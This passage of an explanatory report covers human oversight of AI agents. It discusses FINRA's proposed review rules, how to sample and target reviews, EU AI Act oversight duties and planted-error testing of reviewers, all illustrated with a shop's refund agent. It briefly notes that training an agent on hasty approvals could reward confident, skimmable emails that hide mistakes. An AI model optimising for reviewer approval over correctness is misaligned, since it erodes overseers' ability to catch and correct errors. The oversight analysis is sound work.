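In July 2026, FINRA proposed ending the general requirement for a principal to approve retail communications before use. Each firm would instead write procedures stating which kinds need approval first, based on factors such as how complex the product is, whether the message recommends an investment, who prepared it, and what problems earlier reviews had found. The content standards would stay the same, so a misleading message would still break the rules whether a person or an AI wrote it.

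FINRA gives two main reasons. Firms have found it increasingly difficult to tell social media posts that need approval from interactive ones that don't. AI could also produce messages quickly and in large numbers, and it can be unclear which category they belong to. A chatbot's answer to one customer may be correspondence, while the same text sent to 26 retail customers within 30 days is a retail communication.

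The notice also gives rare figures on messages that a qualified person has already approved. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA's staff, and a principal must approve each one first. From 2023 to 2025, the staff reviewed 172,898 that firms filed after first use and found that 10%, or roughly 17,000, didn't fully comply. Some of the violations were technical. Approval by a trained supervisor still left many faults in place, though the share that principals catch is unknown because nobody reports how many bad drafts they stop.

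Of the 4,501 communications filed before first use, 24% were noncompliant. New firms, which must file widely distributed material in advance during their first year, accounted for 889 of the roughly 1,080 noncompliant filings. Without them, the rate falls to about 6%, so the 24% figure doesn't mean that checking in advance produces worse messages.

FINRA doesn't expect the change to cause any material loss of investor protection, because firms could concentrate on riskier messages. That prediction depends on firms judging the risk correctly. Review after publication can also be slow. In 2025, FINRA's staff took an average of 15 business days to review material filed after use, long enough for many customers to act on a misleading advertisement.

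Three published comments all support the change, though they are too few to represent the industry:

- Mannello, a principal who supervises advertising, argues that firms need the flexibility because digital and AI-assisted content is growing.
- ICFDT (2026), which issues professional credentials, wants firms to record who validated each AI-generated message. It discloses that it would benefit from a rule that gave weight to credentials.
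- Gupta (2026), in *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210*, wants firms to test the AI system before use and monitor it afterwards. He writes that when a model drafts ten thousand messages, "reviewing any one of them is theater."

Gupta is right that reading one message reveals little about the other 9,999, but a random sample is much more informative. If 2% of an agent's emails are wrong, a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. That chance is nearly the same whether the agent sent 1,000 emails or 100,000. Gupta would use sampling for lower-risk messages and send high-risk ones to a person.

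FINRA is still working out how to supervise AI. In its July notice, it asks firms how they review AI-generated messages and what part people play. Citing its 2026 oversight report, FINRA says firms can use generative AI tools to supervise messages if they vet, test and monitor the tools. It suggests rules for handling invented facts and protecting data, and ongoing checks that the tools perform as expected. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that in the 2027 edition of the oversight report, FINRA scrutinizes AI agents and calls on brokerages to tighten their controls on AI.

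### How far the comparison holds

Brokerages can discipline their employees, so a broker who knows that a supervisor may read any email has a reason to be careful with all of them. Reviewing a small sample could therefore prevent some misconduct that the supervisor would never have found. An agent has no such incentive, so sampling its emails helps only if the reviewer finds a mistake and somebody corrects the agent or its instructions.

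An agent may also send far more email than a broker. If a broker writes 20 emails a day and each takes two minutes to read, a supervisor can read a tenth of them in four minutes. If an agent sends 10,000 a day, reading a tenth would take more than 33 hours. Reading a fixed number of emails makes more sense for learning how often such an agent makes mistakes, though it leaves nearly all of the individual mistakes unread.

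An agent may be easier to supervise than brokers in one respect. If it has misread the return policy, it may repeat the mistake with every late refund, and correcting its instructions could fix all later refunds. A brokerage would have to retrain its people, and a reviewer can infer little about the other 35 brokers from one broker's bad email.

The two kinds of reviewer also look for different things. Brokerage supervisors search for complaints, misleading claims and signs of misconduct, which often appear in the wording. The shop's most expensive mistakes depend on facts outside the email. Brokerages look for mistakes of that kind in a separate review of transactions, which Rule 3110 requires a principal to carry out in as much depth as the risk calls for. The shop can do the equivalent without reading the agent's emails, by comparing its refunds with the order dates.

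## Choosing what a person reviews and testing whether it works

Comparing refunds with order dates can also show a reviewer where to look. Suppose the shop's reviewer has one hour a day for the agent's 200 emails. Three of the day's four mistakes are refunds that break the shop's policy, and the fourth gives a customer somebody else's order details. The reviewer could skim every email in 18 seconds, or check 30 of them for two minutes each with the order open. Either way:

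errors found = emails read × share of those emails that are wrong × detection rate

Assume that the reviewer catches 10% of errors when skimming and 60% when checking. Both rates are invented.

| What the reviewer reads | Emails | Errors among them | Errors found per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, skimmed | 200 | 4 | 0.40 |
| A random 30 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| The 30 emails that contain personal details | 30 | 1 | 0.60 |
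| The 30 largest of the day's 40 refunds | 30 | 2.25 | 1.35 |
| 30 refunds that an automated check has flagged | 30 | 3 | 1.80 |

The fourth row assumes that small refunds are wrong as often as large ones, and the fifth row assumes that the check flags all three wrong refunds.

Skimming all 200 emails and checking a random 30 catch almost the same share of errors. Skimming is better only if it catches more than 9% of errors (30/200 × 60%), and it probably doesn't for late refunds, because the emails don't contain the order date. Choosing the right emails to check makes a much bigger difference, because one in ten flagged emails is wrong, compared with one in 50 overall.

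The table counts every error equally, so it understates the value of the third row, reviewing emails with personal details. A reviewer who reads these emails finds only 0.6 errors a day, but those are the ones the shop can't repair later. The review helps only if the shop holds the emails until the reviewer has finished.

### When the flag misses a type of error

The automated check compares refunds with orders, so it never flags an email for disclosing personal details. A reviewer who reads only flagged emails will miss every disclosure, about 20 in a working month. The shop could easily overlook this in its statistics, because the reviewer finds 60% of the errors in the emails they read but only 45% of all errors (1.8 of 4). The 60% wouldn't change if the agent began making two disclosures a day instead of one.

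As with FINRA's word lists, adding a few random emails would eventually reveal the gap. If the reviewer checks 25 flagged emails and 5 of the other 170, they find 1.5 wrong refunds a day instead of 1.8. Their daily chance of finding a disclosure is 5/170 × 60%, or 1.8%, so they would take about 57 working days on average to find the first one. Checking 10 random emails would cut the wait to 28 days but reduce the wrong refunds found to 1.2 a day. Both waits are long, but once the reviewer finds one disclosure, the shop can add a check that compares each recipient with the customer on the order.

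Another way to choose what a person reviews is to use the system's own uncertainty. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system acts alone if the set has one answer, and a person picks if it has several. This made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. But when the system is confident and wrong, the set contains a single wrong answer and no person reviews it.

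### Power, understanding, self-control and intentions

A reviewer must also be able to act on what they find. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions. The table applies these conditions to a manager copied on the agent's emails and to someone watching a dashboard.

| Condition | Meaning | Copied manager | Dashboard operator |
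|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Can cancel a refund before payment, but can't recall the email | Can stop the agent if the screen has that control |
| Epistemic access | Knows enough about the situation, including what to do | Sees the wording but not the order date | Sees the steps, but may still have to open the order |
| Self-control | Can choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping their attention on the job | Has 200 extra emails on top of other work | Spends long periods watching correct work |
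| Fitting intentions | Wants to reduce the risk | May care more about the work their boss measures | May want sessions to finish quickly |

A broken stop button gives a person no causal power, and neither does a workplace that ignores their objections. A manager copied on an AI agent's emails lacks that power if their requests to cancel refunds go unanswered.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. A manager who can't open the shop's orders would therefore not be responsible for missing a late refund, even if the shop had put them in charge. People seem to feel this difference. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one.

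Making reviewers explain their decisions can encourage them to pay attention, but Sterz and colleagues warn that someone who has to file a report after overruling a system may leave a wrong output alone. The shop could avoid this by asking for a short note on every refund the reviewer checks, whether or not they cancel it.

The four conditions come from philosophical and psychological argument, not an experiment, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough. The conditions are useful for finding what an arrangement lacks, but they can't predict how many errors a reviewer will catch. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers can't prevent reviewers from having bad intentions, but can make good intentions more likely by making the work satisfying.

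### What Article 14 requires, and from when

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in its current text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026 for systems used in sensitive areas such as employment and credit assessment, but an amendment moved the date to December 2, 2027, The National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The delay is partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management.

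The refund agent is probably not high-risk. Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, lists eight sensitive areas, including access to essential services. But the European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples such as deciding who can receive public benefits, which is very different from refunding a coffee machine. An agent that rejected job applicants by email would be much more likely to count as high-risk. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* advises companies to record their legal reasons for considering a system high-risk or not, rather than relying on the claim that "it is just a chatbot".

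Suppose a company uses such a hiring agent and copies a human resources manager on each rejection. Article 14 lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| What the overseer must be able to do | Does a copied rejection email make this possible? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Partly, since the manager sees each rejection but not applications the agent has failed to answer |
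| Stay aware of automation bias | No, this takes training or reminders |
| Interpret the output correctly | Barely, because the application isn't in the email |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Yes, if the manager has the authority to reopen an application |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | No, this needs a separate control |

On this reading, a copied email alone would almost certainly not be enough. It could be part of an adequate arrangement if the manager also had the applications, a stop control and enough time. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the question, and the proportionality clause leaves room for argument.

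Sterz and colleagues criticise the list for mixing precise demands, like the stop button, with vague ones, like understanding a system's limits. They also point out that it covers the system's output but not its input. A copied email also shows a reviewer the output without the input.

The company using the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight, but a chart doesn't show that the people named on it have any of these. The company must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, so the 30-day history in some dashboards would not be enough on its own.

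### The data protection supervisor's measures

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published more practical advice in September 2025. Its paper, *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making*, covers automated decisions about people, with or without AI, and offers no legal interpretation. It recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time, train them on examples of the system's failures, and let them overrule the system without fear of consequences. It also recommends that when something goes wrong, organisations look for causes such as an unmanageable number of alerts before they blame the reviewer.

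Two of the paper's cases show how an employer can undermine a reviewer's intentions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, many employees issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. In a European study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, people were no more likely to follow a fair AI system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. If the shop judged its reviewer by customer satisfaction, the reviewer would have little reason to cancel a refund.

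The Supervisor also recommends outside audits of how much reviewers rely on the system. One audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show whether reviewers were careless, either here or with Claude Code's commands.

For critical decisions, the paper suggests the "four-eyes principle", in which a second person checks the first one's decision or both judge the case separately. Separate judgments keep the first opinion from influencing the second. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). But if they share the shop's one hour, they can both read only 15 flagged emails and would find about 1.3 errors a day, compared with 1.8 for one reviewer using the full hour. A second reader makes more sense for the few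 emails whose mistakes the shop can't undo.

Another measure is to collect complaints from the people a decision affects. These would cover errors that the refund check does not, such as refunds the agent wrongly refused.

A copied email doesn't fit this advice well, because the paper concentrates on oversight that can stop a decision before it takes effect. The paper criticises sampling for the same reason. Holding refunds until the manager has checked them would follow its main advice, though the manager would still need the time, training and authority.

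### Protecting reviewers' skills

Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for the developers of agents and the companies that use them. Several address the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, for example by having reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. If the shop's reviewer spent one review hour in 20 answering customers without AI, they would find about 5% fewer errors that month, but they would get regular practice in applying the refund rules they need to judge the agent.

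The authors run no tests of their own and mark which proposals are new. Evidence for the others comes mostly from different kinds of work:

| Proposal | How the shop could use it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the AI's answer | The reviewer reads the customer's email and order first | With AI advice, it partly reduced the advice's influence, but people liked the system less |
| Train people to recognise likely errors | The reviewer studies the agent's past mistakes | Exposure to failures reduced automation bias in research on process control |
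| Enforce breaks | The reviewer works in three 20-minute sessions | Breaks restored attention in vigilance experiments |
| Plant known errors | The shop adds two wrong emails a day | Airports use the method, and laboratory studies have tested it |
| Rotate reviewers and have them practise unaided | The reviewer sometimes answers customers | A search found no tests with people overseeing agents |
| Track whether reviewers seek more evidence when stakes rise | The shop counts how often they open large orders | New proposal, not yet tested |

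*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a similar gap across the field. Most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies where people check mostly artificial tasks.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for combining measures, and point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on a tired reviewer's judgment. That is a good reason to schedule breaks instead of letting reviewers decide when to take them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that recording reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start trying to score well on whatever is recorded, for example by opening every order without reading it.

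Careless reviews could also make the agent worse. If a developer trains the agent on people's approvals, quick approvals would reward confident emails that are easy to skim. The next reviewer would then find mistakes even harder to spot. This loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possible risk that they have not measured.

### Why vigilance costs more as agents improve

Reviewers also need a reason to look for rare errors. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that motivating careful checking gets more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. According to a partly AI-generated summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a company might then sensibly delay using better AI, skip human checks, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

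*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a general version for pay that depends only on the accuracy of the finished work. In its model, the AI makes an error with probability p, and a person who makes an effort catches it with probability q:

P(finished work is wrong) = p × (1 − q)

Without checking, the probability of an incorrect result would be p, so checking improves the chance of a correct result by p × q. If the reviewer values the effort of checking an email at c, a bonus for each correct email must be at least c / (p × q) to make the effort worthwhile.

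At the shop, two minutes of a reviewer's time cost 80 cents. With p at 2% and q at 60%, the bonus would have to be 0.80 / 0.012, or about $67 per correct email. Nearly all the emails are correct even without review, so the shop would pay almost $2,000 a day in bonuses for 30 emails. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.2%, the bonus would have to rise to about $667.

No shop would pay that, and most reviewers earn a salary and care at least somewhat about doing the job well. But the calculation shows why a bonus for accurate results is a bad way to motivate them. A bonus for finding planted errors would avoid the problem, because the shop controls how many it plants. If it planted two among the day's 30 emails and paid $20 for each one found, the reviewer would find 1.2 a day on average and earn $24, the same as an hour's pay. Checking would remain worthwhile however good the agent became.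 The shop would have to deduct something for false alarms, or the reviewer could collect every bonus by stopping every email.

The Wharton summary also suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check. An agent that made all its mistakes on refunds would be easier to oversee than one that made the same number spread across all its tasks.

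### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with planted errors. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who notices it presses a button and immediately learns that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

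*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners detect fewer threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to report one. Planted images make threats appear more often and give screeners feedback they almost never get from real work. The shop has the same problem with rare errors. If its reviewer checked 28 random emails and two with planted errors, about 8.5% of the emails they read would be wrong instead of 2%.

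Planted threats let airports score their screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines whether they also help screeners find real threats. Its four experiments test the effect of spreading planted targets through a search task, whether any benefit extends to targets that look different, what causes it, and whether it depends on feedback. The second question matters most for the shop, because practice at finding planted late refunds may not help a reviewer notice a disclosed address.

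The shop would have to plant errors without harming customers. It could send a planted email only to the reviewer's screen or the copied manager's inbox. The email would also need a matching test order, so that a reviewer who checked for a purchase date would find one. Cancelling the refund must not move real money.

### Scoring the reviewer

A screener's decision has four possible outcomes, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out, because the bag either contains a threat or doesn't and the screener either stops it or lets it through. The same is true of emails. Here is an invented month of results for the shop's reviewer:

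| | Stopped | Let through | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 planted errors | 24 | 16 | Detection rate 60% |
| 500 correct emails | 10 | 490 | False-alarm rate 2% |

Forty planted errors give only a rough score. For a reviewer who catches 60% of them, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or about 15 percentage points, so the true rate could well be anywhere from 45% to 75%. A score of 50% the following month wouldn't show that the reviewer had become less careful. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results over time for this reason. It also recommends a large set of planted items that represent what screeners need to find. A shop that planted only rude emails wouldn't learn whether its reviewer catches late refunds.

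The shop should also measure time to correction. If the reviewer found 6 of the 24 errors after the three-day payment delay had ended, they stopped only 18 of the 40 errors in time, or 45%.

Comparing results at different workloads can show when a reviewer has too much to do. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, cites a study of planted images at airport checkpoints in which detection fell after ten minutes when workload was high. The first drop was 2%, but the decline accelerated as the shift went on. Testers approving Claude Code's commands also did worse in long sessions. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. The shop could compare its reviewer's results in the first and last 20 minutes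 of the hour before deciding whether to split the hour up.

Planted errors can only test for mistakes that somebody has thought of. To estimate how many real errors a reviewer misses, the shop could have a second person check the same emails separately. Suppose the first reviewer finds 10 errors, the second finds 12, and 6 are the same. The first caught half of the errors the second found, which suggests that the first's 10 are about half of all the errors, for a total of about 20. Together they found 16, so they probably both missed about four. The true number will be higher if they tend to overlook the same things.

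Companies can use these scores to compare ways of working as well as individual reviewers. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a report on an expert seminar, suggests comparing different designs and updating them as results come in. The shop could alternate between two screens, one with the purchase date beside each refund and one without. If the date raised detection from 40% to 60%, the shop would need about 95 planted errors per screen for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At two a day, the comparison would take 19 weeks.
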